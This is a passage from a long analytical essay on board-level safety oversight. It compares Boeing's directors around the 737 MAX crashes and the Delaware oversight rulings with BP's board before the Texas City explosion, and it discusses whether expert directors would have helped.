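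John Briggs, who left Boeing's board in 2011, described the same gap, saying the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. The opinion gives no date for his remark, so it can't show that anyone on the board saw the problem before the crashes. The shareholders also named six airlines with board-level safety oversight, including Southwest, Delta and United. Airlines operate aircraft while Boeing designs and builds them, which weakens the comparison, but it is hard to see why a manufacturer's board would have less reason than an airline's to assign safety to a committee.

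The full board did not make up for the missing committee. It set no schedule for reviewing aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss the subject at its meetings. Its discussions of the 737 MAX were mostly about the production schedule, costs and competition. No rule set out what managers had to report about safety, and they told the directors about it when they chose to. Zurn found that what they passed on was either favourable or about business strategy.

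Boeing also had no channel for bringing employees' safety complaints to the board. Managers had received warnings about the 737 MAX before the Lion Air crash, including complaints from Boeing's own staff, but these never reached the directors. This strengthened the accusation that the board had no reporting system, since such a system should have kept the directors informed, although their ignorance would have helped them against the accusation of ignoring red flags.

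BP's board would probably have passed this part of the test in 2005, although Delaware law did not govern a British company. It had a committee that dealt with safety and received annual reports containing serious warnings. Passing would have required very little of the directors, and the committee and its reports did not prevent the explosion.

#### The years before the 737 MAX

According to the facts in the opinion, Boeing had safety problems before the 737 MAX crashes, so its directors had more reason to spend time on safety than a board whose company had never had such trouble. The FAA grounded the 787 Dreamliner in 2013 after fires in its lithium-ion batteries, and a year later the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, found that Boeing had not properly tested the battery system. In December 2015 Boeing agreed to pay the FAA $12 million, with up to $24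 million more if it failed to make promised improvements, to resolve thirteen pending or potential cases about quality control and safety rules.

Zurn took these facts from the shareholders' complaint and the documents attached to it, so one side selected them. For example, the shareholders contrasted twenty safety violations that the FAA found at Boeing between 2000 and 2020 with only three at Airbus. Airbus's main safety regulator is European, so FAA counts are weak evidence of which company was safer. The shareholders also claimed that Boeing's culture moved from engineering to profit after it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. That may well be true, but Boeing's directors had not yet had a chance to call witnesses against it. Whether or not it is true, anyone could confirm from the committees' charters that the board had no safety committee.

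#### What the directors knew about their own neglect

A missing committee could be an innocent mistake, so Zurn also needed some reason to think that the directors knew they were neglecting their job. She found one in press interviews that David Calhoun, the lead director, gave after the second crash. He said the board had met very quickly after the Lion Air crash, had taken part in evaluating the aircraft's risks and had considered grounding it. Internal records suggested that none of this was true. Zurn reasoned that directors who falsely claimed to have done these things probably knew they should have done them.

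This is a fair inference about Calhoun in the spring of 2019, when two aircraft had crashed and people were asking about the board. The inference is weaker for what he understood before October 2018, and weaker still for the other directors, who did not give those interviews. The directors responded with a *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, pointing out that the court had only a "partial record". They expected the full record, including complete transcripts of Calhoun's remarks, to help them. Boeing's suit settled before trial, so that expectation was never tested.

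### The board between the two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. The directors had about four and a half months between the crashes to ask whether the 737 MAX was safe to fly.

Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive and chairman, first wrote to the directors about the Lion Air crash roughly a week after it happened. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for pilots to follow if a faulty sensor caused the aircraft to push its nose down. In mid-November *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about the new flight-control software. The report reached the directors, and Muilenburg assured them that the aircraft was safe and the press was wrong.

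The board held its first call about the crash on 23 November, the day after Thanksgiving and 25 days after the accident. Attendance was optional. Muilenburg and other executives had already circulated talking points that expressed scepticism about media reports on MCAS's role.

The crash first appeared on the board's formal agenda at its regular meeting in December. The directors concentrated on restoring profitability and efficiency. The Audit Committee also considered the crash, mainly in terms of supply chains, factory disruption and legal exposure. In February 2019, a month before the second crash, the board met again and discussed production and a planned increase in the 737 MAX's production rate, but not MCAS or the aircraft's safety. The directors decided to put off any investigation of their own while the official ones continued.

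#### Why the Lion Air crash was a red flag

In her 2026 ruling, Zurn set out several conditions a warning must meet to count as a red flag under Delaware law. It must reach the directors, be clear enough that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty, and resemble the harm that follows. A report about one kind of safety problem therefore does not count as a warning about another.

The Lion Air crash meets all of these conditions more easily than most warnings do. The directors knew about the crash, which killed everyone on board a new type of aircraft. Within weeks, the press was linking it to a particular piece of software. The later crash involved the same software and another false sensor reading. The shareholders could point to a prominent event as the warning, rather than a line in a routine report.

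The directors' best argument was that they had not ignored the first crash. They had received updates, Boeing's engineers were working on a software change, official investigators were looking into the cause, and the FAA had allowed the 737 MAX to keep flying. Delaware judges do not second-guess a board's response to a warning merely because it turned out to be wrong. If the directors had discussed whether the aircraft was safe and reached the wrong answer, they would probably have had a good defence.

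But Zurn found no sign that the directors had discussed it. On the facts pleaded, they treated the crash as a problem of publicity, litigation and production, and accepted management's assurances without testing them. The Indonesian report eventually listed nine contributing factors, so waiting for investigators to establish the cause is easy to defend, but the directors' failure to ask whether passengers should fly on the aircraft in the meantime is much harder to justify.

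### The claims that failed

The judge let only one claim go ahead, that the directors had failed to oversee safety. She dismissed a similar claim against Boeing's officers, including Greg Hyslop, the chief engineer, and Kevin McAllister, who had run the commercial aircraft business since 2016.

The court dismissed the claims against the officers, even though they were much closer to the 737 MAX than any outside director, because of the rules on who can decide to sue. The directors could not fairly decide whether Boeing should sue them, so the shareholders could make that decision instead. But the shareholders had not shown that the directors were also unable to decide fairly whether Boeing should sue its officers, so that decision stayed with the board. The dismissal did not clear the officers of wrongdoing. Muilenburg remained a defendant because he had also been a director.

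Zurn dismissed a further claim about how the board had handled Muilenburg's departure. The directors had let him retire in December 2019 instead of firing him, and he had kept valuable compensation. According to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability on all but one of the claims against them.

### How the shareholders used Boeing's own records

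The shareholders drew much of their complaint from internal records obtained under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. Without those records, they could have alleged that the board neglected safety, but they could hardly have said which subjects the Audit Committee discussed in 2014 or what executives planned to tell the directors on 23 November. The court requires specific facts like these before it lets shareholders sue in the company's name.

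By quoting the records in their complaint, the shareholders allowed the judge to read the full documents, and Boeing's lawyers submitted exhibits that they thought would correct the shareholders' account. The shareholders' lawyer particularly disputed the use of Muilenburg's talking points, calling them only a draft and pointing out that nobody had shown that he read them to the board. Zurn considered them anyway because the shareholders had relied on them too. She used Boeing's exhibits only to check whether the complaint had misrepresented the documents or drawn unreasonable conclusions from them, and found that the exhibits supported the shareholders.

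The judge followed a 2020 Delaware decision in assuming that if a record helpful to Boeing was missing from the documents it produced, that record did not exist. Boeing knew better than anyone which records would show its board working on safety, and it had a strong reason to hand them over. If companies could produce only some of their records and later hint at better ones, shareholders could not plead specific facts about what a board had failed to do.

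If the board had regularly discussed the safety of its aircraft for eight years, its minutes and papers would almost certainly mention it. The lack of records therefore strongly supports Zurn's finding that the board had no regular process. It is weaker support for any claim about what a particular director asked Muilenburg in November 2018, because a single telephone call might leave no record.

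Law firms concluded that boards should document their oversight of safety. Radin and Glasser (2021) put this advice in the full title of their memorandum, *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight*, which refers to "mission critical" product safety risks. One could worry that this produces little besides paperwork, because records can prove that information reached the board but not that anyone there understood it. Boeing's later board did benefit from its paperwork. In the suit that Zurn dismissed in 2026, the shareholders spent ninety-five pages of their complaint reciting reports that the directors had received about manufacturing and safety, and she took those reports as evidence that the directors were doing their job.

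### Whether the ruling requires safety expertise

The opinion does discuss the directors' backgrounds in its account of the facts, which states that many of Boeing's board seats went to "political insiders or executives with financial expertise". It gives the example of Kenneth Duberstein, a lobbyist who was a director of McDonnell Douglas and then of Boeing for thirty years and served as lead director from 2005 until 2018. His successor as lead director, Calhoun, was a private equity executive. The opinion also repeats a description of James McNerney, the chief executive from 2005 to 2015, as "a non-engineer with no technical skills whatsoever".

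Most of this comes from the complaint, which portrays Boeing as having pushed its engineers away from top management. The passages that Zurn cites contrast Boeing's early executives, who were "conversant in engineering requirements", with McNerney, and mention that the headquarters moved from Seattle to Chicago in 2001 to get away from the engineers. But the opinion contains no equivalent of the CSB's statement that no BP director had a background in process safety. It refers only to "many" seats on Boeing's board. Muilenburg had worked at Boeing since 1985, and another director, Lawrence Kellner, had run Continental Airlines.

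Zurn's reasoning did not depend on the directors' backgrounds. She relied on the missing committee, the missing schedule, the irregular reports and what the directors did after the Lion Air crash. Directors without engineering backgrounds could have fixed all of these by putting aircraft safety on the agenda every quarter and requiring the chief engineer to report on it. A board of aviation experts that never discussed safety would have faced the same claim.

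Directors who lack expertise are more likely to misjudge a danger, but doing so is at worst a breach of the duty of care. Good faith concerns what directors honestly try to do. In some cases, experts could even be more exposed to a claim of bad faith, because it is easier to accuse a director of deliberately ignoring a warning that she plainly understood.

People who cite the Boeing case as requiring expert directors may be thinking of the settlement negotiated after the ruling, in which Boeing promised that at least three directors would have knowledge or experience of aviation, engineering or product safety. By 2026 Boeing had a safety committee whose members had extensive expertise of this kind, and Zurn mentioned it when she described the board. But she again focused on the directors' effort, dismissing the new suit because safety was on the agenda of every meeting and the directors received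 regular reports on the risks. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), the decision suggests that boards should assign clear responsibility for each mission-critical risk, but it sets no fixed framework for how they should analyse it.

Expertise might still help a board meet the standard. A director who has investigated air accidents is likely to ask for safety reports unprompted, and her questions would appear in the minutes. The ruling gives companies a reason to appoint such a director but doesn't require them to.

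### Did the judge rely on hindsight?

Delaware law presumes that directors act in good faith "even if their actions turn out poorly in hindsight". One can object that the court overlooked this presumption in its 2021 ruling. The lack of a safety committee looks scandalous after 346 deaths, but it was how Boeing's board had worked before the crashes, and shareholders had kept re-electing its members year after year.

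The objection does little to weaken the finding that the board had no system for overseeing safety. It was clear before the crashes that safety is mission-critical for a company that builds airliners, and the Dreamliner fires and the settlement with the FAA had already given the directors two occasions to think about how they oversaw it. Nobody would have sued if neither aircraft had crashed, but the board would still have lacked an oversight system.

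Zurn's 2026 dismissal of the later suit is also evidence that she doesn't treat every accident as proof of bad faith. Another serious failure had occurred at the same company a few years later, but she held that directors are not liable merely because a general risk came true. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) concludes that such claims remain difficult to plead even after a major accident. The dismissal can't prove that hindsight had no influence in 2021, but a judge who inferred bad faith from disasters would probably have let both suits go ahead.

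Boeing's directors have a better complaint about timing. The Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand* on 18 June 2019, three months after the second crash. Zurn's list of what Boeing's board lacked closely follows the list in *Marchand* of what Blue Bell's board lacked, which no Boeing director could have read during the period at issue. The duty itself dates from *Caremark* in 1996. Still, a cautious lawyer in 2017 might well have advised the board that an Audit Committee with general responsibility for risk was enough.

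The months between the crashes are especially easy to misjudge in hindsight, because we now know that a second 737 MAX would crash for much the same reason as the first. In November 2018 the directors had press reports, an FAA order and the chief executive's assurance that the aircraft was safe, and flying it was still legal. The legality matters because Delaware judges give directors more freedom over business risks than over breaches of the law. The judges also define red flags inconsistently. Some of the decisions that Zurn cited in 2026 require signs of obvious lawbreaking, while others also count signs that the company was "otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". The Lion Air crash was clearly a sign of trauma ahead, but a much less obvious sign that Boeing was breaking the law. Under the stricter definition, the directors might have defeated the claim that they ignored a red flag,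 and the shareholders would have had to rely on the board's failure to set up any oversight of safety.

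## Whether the directors lacked knowledge, information or effort

If the directors of BP and Boeing lacked knowledge, we would expect to find that they received plain warnings and misread them, and that an expert with the same papers would have reacted differently. If they lacked information, we would expect their papers to look fairly harmless while the alarming figures stayed at lower levels of the company. An expert would then have done little better than anyone else, unless she noticed what the papers left out. If they lacked effort, we would expect meetings with no time for safety, promised figures that nobody asked for again, and silence even from directors who knew the subject.

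These explanations are hard to separate in practice. A director who doesn't know that overdue inspections are a danger sign won't ask about them, and the minutes will look the same as if she knew but didn't care. The directors' careers help to distinguish the two, because ignorance is a weak explanation for a board's failure to ask if one of its members knew enough to do so.

### Who sat on the two boards

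BP's *Annual Report 2004*, dated 7 February 2005, has biographies of all 19 directors as they stood six weeks before the explosion. Thirteen were non-executives, and most came from finance, government or consumer business. The chairman, Peter Sutherland, also chaired Goldman Sachs International. Others had led companies in hotels, food, household goods, pharmaceuticals and electricity. The non-executives also included an economist, a former Canadian finance minister, a college president, a former head of the Swire Pacific conglomerate and Douglas Flint, the finance director of HSBC. Flint was chairing a review of the Turnbull guidance on internal control, so he knew very well what British boards should check, but he had joined BP's board only in January.

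Two non-executives had worked close to engineering. Charles Knight spent twelve years at a firm of consulting engineers before he ran Emerson Electric. Robin Nicholson had managed the European arm of Inco, a nickel producer, served as chief scientific adviser in the British Cabinet Office and been an executive director of the glassmaker Pilkington. Both sat on the committee that set executives' pay, but not on the Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee, which received the safety reports. The college president, Walter Massey, chaired that committee, and its other members were the former finance minister, the former head of Swire Pacific and the chairman of Unilever's Dutch parent company. Knight and Nicholson retired on 14 April 2005, according to BP's annual report for that year, but the chairman had announced their departure before the explosion.

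The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) says that no director has a background in refinery operations or process safety. That looks a little too sweeping given the experience of the six executive directors, who had 152 years of service between them at BP and the companies it had taken over. John Manzoni had been chief executive of refining and marketing since 2002. Iain Conn had run petrochemicals, and his biography listed "refining" among his earlier jobs, though a year later BP changed this to "commercial refining", which sounds less like running a plant. The claim can still be right if a background in refinery operations means having operated a refinery, since none of the biographies mentions that or any work in process safety. The claim is also in the present tense, so strictly it describes the board two years after the explosion, but judging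 by the biographies it fits the non-executives of 2005 just as well.

Whether Knight or Nicholson had safety domain expertise depends on how much a general engineering career teaches about one particular technology. An engineer tends to ask what happens when a part fails, and would probably have followed an explanation of the blowdown drum faster than a banker. But BP's board most needed to know that a low injury rate is almost no guide to the risk of an explosion, and someone can make nickel or glass for decades without learning that. Two members of the Baker Panel did have safety domain expertise. Dennis Hendershot had worked for more than 35 years in chemical process development, plant design and process safety, and Paul Tebo had been in charge of safety at the chemical company DuPont. None of BP's non-executives had a comparable background.

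Boeing's board in 2018 was closer to its company's business. Muilenburg, the chief executive, was a longtime Boeing engineer, and Kellner had run an airline. Edmund Giambastiani was a retired admiral who had served in nuclear submarines, where crews work under strict safety discipline. David Calhoun was a veteran of General Electric, which makes jet engines (MacLellan, 2024, *Boeing's board faces scrutiny yet again*). Several of these directors knew enough about aviation or dangerous machinery to ask how Boeing checked that its aircraft were safe, though their experience did not amount to knowing how to design flight-control software that can handle a faulty sensor.

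Kellner, the outside director who had run an airline, is the most telling case. He chaired the Audit Committee at the time of the crashes. That committee handled risk and should have asked about safety, but on the court's reading of the records it never discussed aircraft safety. In 2020 the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote at shareholder meetings, recommended voting against him because he had chaired the committee during the crashes. Vanguard, Boeing's largest shareholder, did so and cited "control failures". His case counts against ignorance as the main explanation at Boeing, though running an airline and certifying an aircraft require different expertise.

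### BP's falling incident count

BP's case is less clear, because its committee received real warnings along with statistics that seemed to show things getting better. In the report for 2003, managers told the committee that new risk management plans had reduced the number of serious incidents involving the integrity of equipment:

| | 2002 | 2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity-related major incidents | 63 | 37 | −26 |
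| Integrity-related high-potential incidents | 477 | 402 | −75 |

A high-potential incident is one that could easily have become a major incident. The Baker Panel objected that process accidents are too rare for such a comparison to mean much.

This objection is only partly right, because chance alone is a weak explanation for the fall in either major or high-potential incidents. If incidents happen independently and the underlying rate stayed the same, a yearly count varies by roughly its square root, and the difference between two counts has a standard error of about the square root of their sum. Major incidents fell by 26, from 63 to 37. The standard error is √(63 + 37) = 10, so the fall is 2.6 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference that large only about once in a hundred tries. High-potential incidents fell by 75, from 477 to 402. The standard error is √(477 + 402), or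 about 30, so that fall is 2.5 standard errors.

Assuming that incidents are independent makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because one badly run site, or one change in how people classify incidents, can produce a cluster of them. If clustering doubled the variance, the standard error for major incidents would be about 14, and the fall of 26 would be much weaker evidence of a change. Still, a director could reasonably have concluded that something had changed between 2002 and 2003.

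But the panel's objection holds for any single refinery. Texas City had two major incidents in 2002, two in 2003 and five in 2004. The rise of three has a standard error of about 2.6, so even a director with the refinery's own figures couldn't have distinguished it from chance. BP's total was large enough to reveal a trend, but it couldn't show where the danger was.

More seriously, the total could fall without any refinery becoming safer, for example if people stopped reporting incidents. In the panel's survey, 47 per cent of operators and 61 per cent of contractors at Texas City agreed that workers generally don't bother to report minor process incidents and near misses. BP's own investigators found that employees there regarded small fires as a "fact of life". The panel concluded that BP's system probably led to under-reporting at all five American refineries.

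The figures for high-potential incidents support the same conclusion. Near misses should be much more common than accidents, yet Whiting reported no high-potential incidents from 2000 to 2002, when it had ten major incidents. BP's five American refineries together reported four in 2002 and twelve in 2003. If BP counted consistently, these refineries supplied at most four of the 477 in the committee's report, and their number was rising while the total fell. The improvement that managers described to the directors must then have happened almost entirely outside those refineries.

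Incident counts are also a poor measure of whether the safeguards still work. Between 2002 and 2004, overdue inspections were rising at Whiting and leaks were rising at Toledo. A missed inspection doesn't show up in incident counts until a pipe bursts. A process safety expert on the committee would very likely have known this and asked for the inspection figures. This is the best evidence that a lack of knowledge mattered at BP.

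In the same report for 2003, managers told the committee that BP's sites were applying the process safety standard inconsistently, and credited plans for meeting that standard with a 41 per cent fall in major incidents. Both statements can be true, but a careful reader might also have asked how a standard that many sites weren't properly following could have reduced major incidents so much in a year. The question required no engineering knowledge, and an accountant might even have been more likely than an engineer to ask it.

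#### What never reached the directors

Much of the worst safety news never got close to the board. BP audited each refinery's process safety every three years, and the auditors sent their report to the refinery's own managers and safety staff. According to the Baker Panel, little if any of this information reached executive management. The chief executive of refining and marketing heard either that a site was in compliance or that certain things needed attention, and might receive a summary of findings a few times a year. BP did not review its old audits for problems shared by several refineries until 2006.

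That chief executive was Manzoni, so at least one director was in a position to learn more. He had also visited Texas City in July 2004. The panel said that executives "certainly could have requested" the audit information. It was therefore not sent up partly because people who had worked in the industry for decades did not ask for it.

BP's leaders don't seem to have been hiding anything. John Browne, the group chief executive, wrote in his letter to shareholders in BP's 2004 report that the company's safety record had "improved for the eighth year running", although eleven people had died. The report's highlights page charted injuries that kept people off work and gave the number of spills larger than a barrel, which had fallen from 635 to 578. Texas City alone recorded 607 losses of containment that year, including small ones. The Independent reported that the panel thought that BP had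 a "corporate blind spot" about process safety and that its executives apparently believed they were dealing with it properly.

BP had reason to know that its senior leaders understood too little about process safety. An investigation of the accidents at its Grangemouth complex in 2000 found that BP needed to build "awareness and competencies in process safety" among senior leaders so that they could weigh cost against safety sensibly. The CSB reported that BP's internal auditors reviewed 35 business units in 2004 and found that managers lacked competence in health and safety. The committee's own report for that year listed safety awareness at senior levels as a continuing risk.

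Lack of information therefore seems to have been the most direct failure at BP's board. The directors had general warnings and misleading totals, but no figures that would have let them single out Texas City. The information was bad because the people who chose it didn't understand process safety well enough, and the directors didn't know enough to reject it. Effort was also lacking, since nobody seems to have followed up on the inspection figures that managers had promised, although the committee did read about safety every year.

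A safety expert would probably have improved what the committee asked for. It is much less certain that this would have saved the fifteen people killed at Texas City. She would have needed to ask for figures on each refinery by about 2003, receive accurate ones, and persuade the other directors to spend money or shut down a unit before March 2005.

### How little a clean record proves

BP's directors had seen some serious accidents. A board whose company has had none is in an even harder position, because a long run without disaster feels like evidence of good management.

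Imagine two plants. One has a 1-in-50 chance of a catastrophe each year, and the other has a 1-in-500 chance. The first is ten times as dangerous. If each year is independent, their chances of getting through ten years without a catastrophe are:

- Dangerous plant: (1 − 1/50)¹⁰ ≈ 82 per cent
- Safer plant: (1 − 1/500)¹⁰ ≈ 98 per cent

A director who at first thought a plant equally likely to be the safer or the dangerous kind should still put the chance that it is the dangerous kind at about 45 per cent after ten clean years. The clean record would have to last about 127 years to be ten times as likely at the safer plant as at the dangerous one.

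A director can learn faster when the company has several plants. Five dangerous plants have a 36 per cent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe at any of them, compared with 90 per cent for five safer ones. But she can only pool their records if the plants are alike. BP's American refineries differed a good deal, so she couldn't have learned much about Texas City from the good years at Cherry Point.

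The arithmetic explains why safety specialists insist on leading indicators. A director can learn this month whether a plant has done its inspections, without waiting for a century of accident records. A catastrophe in any given year is ten times as likely at the dangerous plant as at the safer one, so a single catastrophe would raise the same director's estimate of the chance that the plant is the dangerous one from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent.

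Boeing's directors received evidence of this second kind in October 2018, when a new type of aircraft crashed less than two years after the FAA had certified it. A crash can also come from poor maintenance or crew mistakes, so this one should have changed their beliefs less than in the example, but still by a large amount. Recognizing this doesn't require a degree in aeronautics.

### What an expert could have asked Boeing

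By the middle of November 2018 the directors had an FAA order about a faulty sensor and a press report about software that Boeing hadn't properly explained to pilots. A director who knew flight safety could have turned these into precise questions:

- How many sensors have to fail before this software pushes the nose down?
- If the pilots correct it, can it do the same thing again?
- How long do they have to react, and how did Boeing test that?
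- How likely is another such failure before the software fix is ready?
- Does the chief engineer think that the aircraft should keep flying until then?

The answer to the first question was one, and the answer to the second was yes. Boeing's engineers had designed the system and could have given the board both answers in an afternoon. Muilenburg told the directors, roughly, that the aircraft was safe, which would not have answered either question. Asking precise questions is probably the most useful thing an expert on a board can do, because a chief executive can answer a vague question with a vague assurance but has to find out the answer to a precise one.

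Expertise would have mattered most on the third question. The House committee later blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, so the board might have received a sincere but wrong answer. A generalist would have had to accept it, but someone who had investigated air accidents might have asked whether Boeing had tested how ordinary pilots behaved with several alarms sounding at once, or had merely assumed it.

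Before the Lion Air crash, questions were of little use to the board without a reporting system. A director couldn't have asked about MCAS without knowing it existed, and no regular report would have told her. She could have asked a general question, such as which single failures could cause the new aircraft to crash, but she would have had to think of it herself and find time for it at meetings about production and cost. An expert who understood this would have started by demanding regular safety reports, and the board didn't need an expert to do that.

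The objection is much weaker after the crash. A board can call in the chief engineer whether or not it has a safety committee, and Boeing's directors had more than four months to do so. The last question on the list requires no expertise.

Lack of effort is therefore the best explanation for Boeing. More knowledge would have helped the directors judge what they were told in reply to their questions, but on the record before the court they hadn't asked any. Nell Minow, a corporate governance specialist whom MacLellan interviewed, thinks the board felt little pressure to change because Boeing has only one major competitor and a secure flow of government and airline contracts, and so it let the company put finance ahead of engineering. This is one critic's opinion, formed after the event, and she owned Boeing shares. But it would explain why experienced directors asked so little, which a lack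 of knowledge would not.

### What research on expert directors has found

Two companies can't show whether expert directors usually make a difference. The most relevant large study, *When experts become liabilities* by Almandoz and Tilcsik, examined whether community banks in the United States did better or worse with more bankers on their boards. It covered more than 1,300 banks over 17 years and defined a domain expert as a director whose main professional experience was in the company's own industry. According to IESE Business School (2016), where Almandoz taught, the study found that banks were more likely to fail if banking experts dominated their boards.

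The study does not imply that boards should avoid experts. The researchers expected harm when decisions were especially uncertain, for instance when a bank was growing fast or operated in an unpredictable market. The proportion of experts also mattered. Almandoz illustrated this by comparing a board with five bankers among its ten directors to one with only two. According to IESE's summary, a bank probably still needs at least a couple of directors with deep knowledge of the industry.

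This result may not apply to refineries or aircraft. The study measured whether banks failed, and a bank can fail without anyone getting hurt. Nobody assigned the directors at random, so a bank that was already taking large risks, or already in trouble, may have recruited more bankers. A banker on a bank's board is also an expert in the business, while the CSB wanted an expert in how the company's operations could kill people. A closer equivalent in banking would be someone who had spent a career studying why banks collapse.

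The number of experts on BP's board depends on the definition. Six of the nineteen directors were executives who had made their careers in the oil industry, which made them domain experts in Almandoz and Tilcsik's sense. No director met the CSB's standard. Adding the one director that the CSB asked for would have raised the proportion of domain experts to seven in twenty, well short of the five in ten in Almandoz's example.

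Growth Business' *Generalists, not specialists* reports that a 2024 study by Nili and Shapira found that specialist directors often lose influence over time, particularly when their technical knowledge falls behind. Because this is a trade publication's summary of someone else's work, it deserves much less weight than the banking study. The idea is plausible, though more so for software than for refineries, since someone who learned about relief valves in 1985 would still have understood the problem at Texas City.

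None of this research measured accidents. People who argue for putting safety experts on boards therefore reason from disasters like these two, and those who argue against it rely largely on evidence from banks.

### Shared blind spots and deference

The two main worries about experts are that they may have picked up the same habits of thought as the managers they are supposed to check, and that their colleagues may stop thinking for themselves. Suppose BP's committee had included a former refinery manager when it read that major incidents had fallen from 63 to 37. If she had nodded, the college president and the former finance minister would probably have moved on to the next item. Growth Business calls this deference "authority bias". Her presence might have made a board of amateurs even less likely to ask how a poorly applied standard had achieved so much.

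BP's auditors are good evidence for the first worry. The company required them to have at least ten years' experience, and nearly all were BP employees from other sites. The Baker Panel thought they arrived with a fixed view of how BP did things. At Toledo and Whiting, the panel's engineers found problems that BP's auditors had missed in an earlier audit. Pressure in the rupture disk assemblies at Whiting had been a problem for seven years. When BP investigated, it blamed a failure to recognise the hazard and to follow procedure. When the panel's engineers looked again, they found poor training, weak reviews and no proper system for managers to check the work.

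Both groups of experts looked at the same refineries, and the outsiders saw more. That suggests the problem was the auditors' closeness to BP, not expertise itself. The comparison isn't quite fair to the auditors, because a BP audit usually lasted one working week while the panel's engineers had two, and the engineers came after a disaster, when everyone knew where to look. But it supports answering the objection by choosing experts who have not spent their careers in the company.

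A director from another company may still share the industry's assumptions. The CSB wanted a director with experience of refinery operations, which in practice means someone from a rival oil company. Reliance on injury rates was common in the industry, so a rival's former refining chief might well have found BP's figures as reassuring as Browne did. The Baker Panel included experts from outside the oil industry. Frank Bowman had run the US Navy's nuclear reactors, Nancy Leveson worked on the safety of aerospace systems and software, and Douglas Wiegmann had been an aviation psychologist. They would have needed help with the details of a distillation tower, but they had no attachment to the way oil companies measured safety.

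Deference is harder to prevent, because relying on people who know more is usually sensible. Specialists can also defer to everyone else. The American Association for Physician Leadership describes directors with narrow expertise who become passive when the discussion leaves their field. At BP, the most dangerous decision of 2004 was a 25 per cent budget cut, and a process safety expert who left budgets to the bankers on the board would have said nothing about it.

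A board can reduce both kinds of deference by deciding in advance who must speak. It can ask the expert how each large budget cut will affect maintenance and inspections, and require another director, with no technical background, to challenge her answer. This costs almost nothing, but it works only if the other directors have learned enough to understand her. The Baker Panel wanted directors to have that understanding when it listed competence as a duty of every director.

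## What BP changed, and the Deepwater Horizon disaster

After Texas City, BP gave its board better information about safety and a specialist adviser, but for years it did not appoint the expert director that the CSB had asked for. On 20 April 2010, three years into this arrangement, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded while working for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. The disaster is an imperfect test of BP's reforms, because the company had only partly carried them out and had aimed many of them at refineries.

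### An adviser instead of a director

BP reorganised the board's Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee in 2006, before either investigation reported, and added "Safety" to the front of its name. In May 2007 the board chose L. Duane Wilson, a former member of the Baker Panel, as its independent monitor. According to PI Process Instrumentation's *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems* (2007), he was to monitor progress on the panel's recommendations at BP's five American refineries. He briefed the safety committee directly.

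Oil & Gas Journal's *Refiners apply safety lessons from BP Texas City explosion* (2008) summarizes Wilson's first report, which he presented in May 2008. He thought BP was making substantial progress. The number of overdue process safety tasks had fallen significantly, and all five refineries had improved on matters such as where they placed buildings. But three years after the long shifts at Texas City, staff were still working so much overtime that it could impair their performance. Wilson also wanted refining managers to track every kind of unfinished safety task and report the overdue ones to all levels of the group. The old chain of summaries would probably have left out complaints this specific.

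BP also created a quarterly report called the Orange Book, which went to senior executives and the board. BP told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) that its quarterly report covered fires, leaks, spills, overdue inspections and assessments of major accident risks. Managers had promised the committee the figure for overdue inspections in the report for 2002 and then left it out. In January 2013 the CSB closed its separate recommendation on refinery indicators as fulfilled, relying on BP's own account that the safety committee reviewed these measures.

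BP argued that hiring Wilson met at least the intent of the CSB's recommendation to appoint a new director. John Bresland, then the CSB's chairman, pointed out in 2008 that the agency had asked for someone on the board. BP hired Wilson to study five refineries, while a director can ask about any part of the business and votes on budgets and whether to keep the chief executive. Wilson could probably spend more time on refineries than a part-time director could, though.

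His work did not guarantee that BP fixed the problems. OSHA's inspectors returned to Texas City in 2009 and cited BP for 439 wilful violations. They also warned that BP had still not finished identifying which alarms in each unit were critical to process safety, although an alarm that failed to sound had contributed to the 2005 explosion. In August 2010 BP agreed to pay $50.6 million for failing to correct hazards OSHA had already identified, then the largest penalty in OSHA's history.

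### Who joined the board, and when

Five of the non-executive directors who joined around the time of the disaster had these backgrounds:

| Joined | Director | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2010 | Paul Anderson | Former chief executive of the mining group BHP Billiton and two other energy companies |
| 2 April 2010 | Ian Davis | Former head of the consultancy McKinsey |
| November 2010 | Frank Bowman | Former head of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme |
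| November 2010 | Brendan Nelson | Former vice-chairman of the accountancy firm KPMG in Britain |
| 1 January 2012 | Andrew Shilston | Finance chief of Rolls-Royce, earlier at two oil companies |

Only Anderson and Davis joined the board before the rig exploded. BP (2010) announced Anderson's appointment eleven weeks before the disaster, and Convenience Store News' *BP Board Appoints Non-Executive Director* describes all three companies he had led as energy companies. Davis had been a director for 18 days when the rig exploded, based on the date in Neftegaz.ru's *New member of the BP board of directors*. Shilston, whose appointment BP (2011) announced in December 2011, brought mainly financial experience.

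Bowman is the one whose career was in preventing catastrophes. BP (2010) confirms that he joined the board and had served on the Baker Panel. The announcement is dated 7 November on BP's website and 8 November in the copy BP filed with the American securities regulator. Either way, he joined more than six months after the disaster, so his appointment can't count as one of the reforms in place when it happened.

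Bowman had spent more than 38 years in the navy and then led the Nuclear Energy Institute. BP's chairman, Carl-Henric Svanberg, cited his long safety experience and his knowledge of BP. Some of that knowledge came from sitting on an advisory council to BP America, so he wasn't a complete outsider. He also had not made his career in refining, so he only partly matched the CSB's original request.

### Why the CSB closed its recommendation in 2016

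The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) closed the recommendation on 25 May 2016, more than nine years after issuing it, and classed BP's response as an "acceptable alternative action". The CSB listed three measures that BP had offered instead of the single recommended appointment. The safety committee and senior management regularly reviewed leading and lagging indicators. An independent refinery expert advised the committee. BP had also added several directors with backgrounds "related to the effective oversight of process safety" in its refineries and other businesses.

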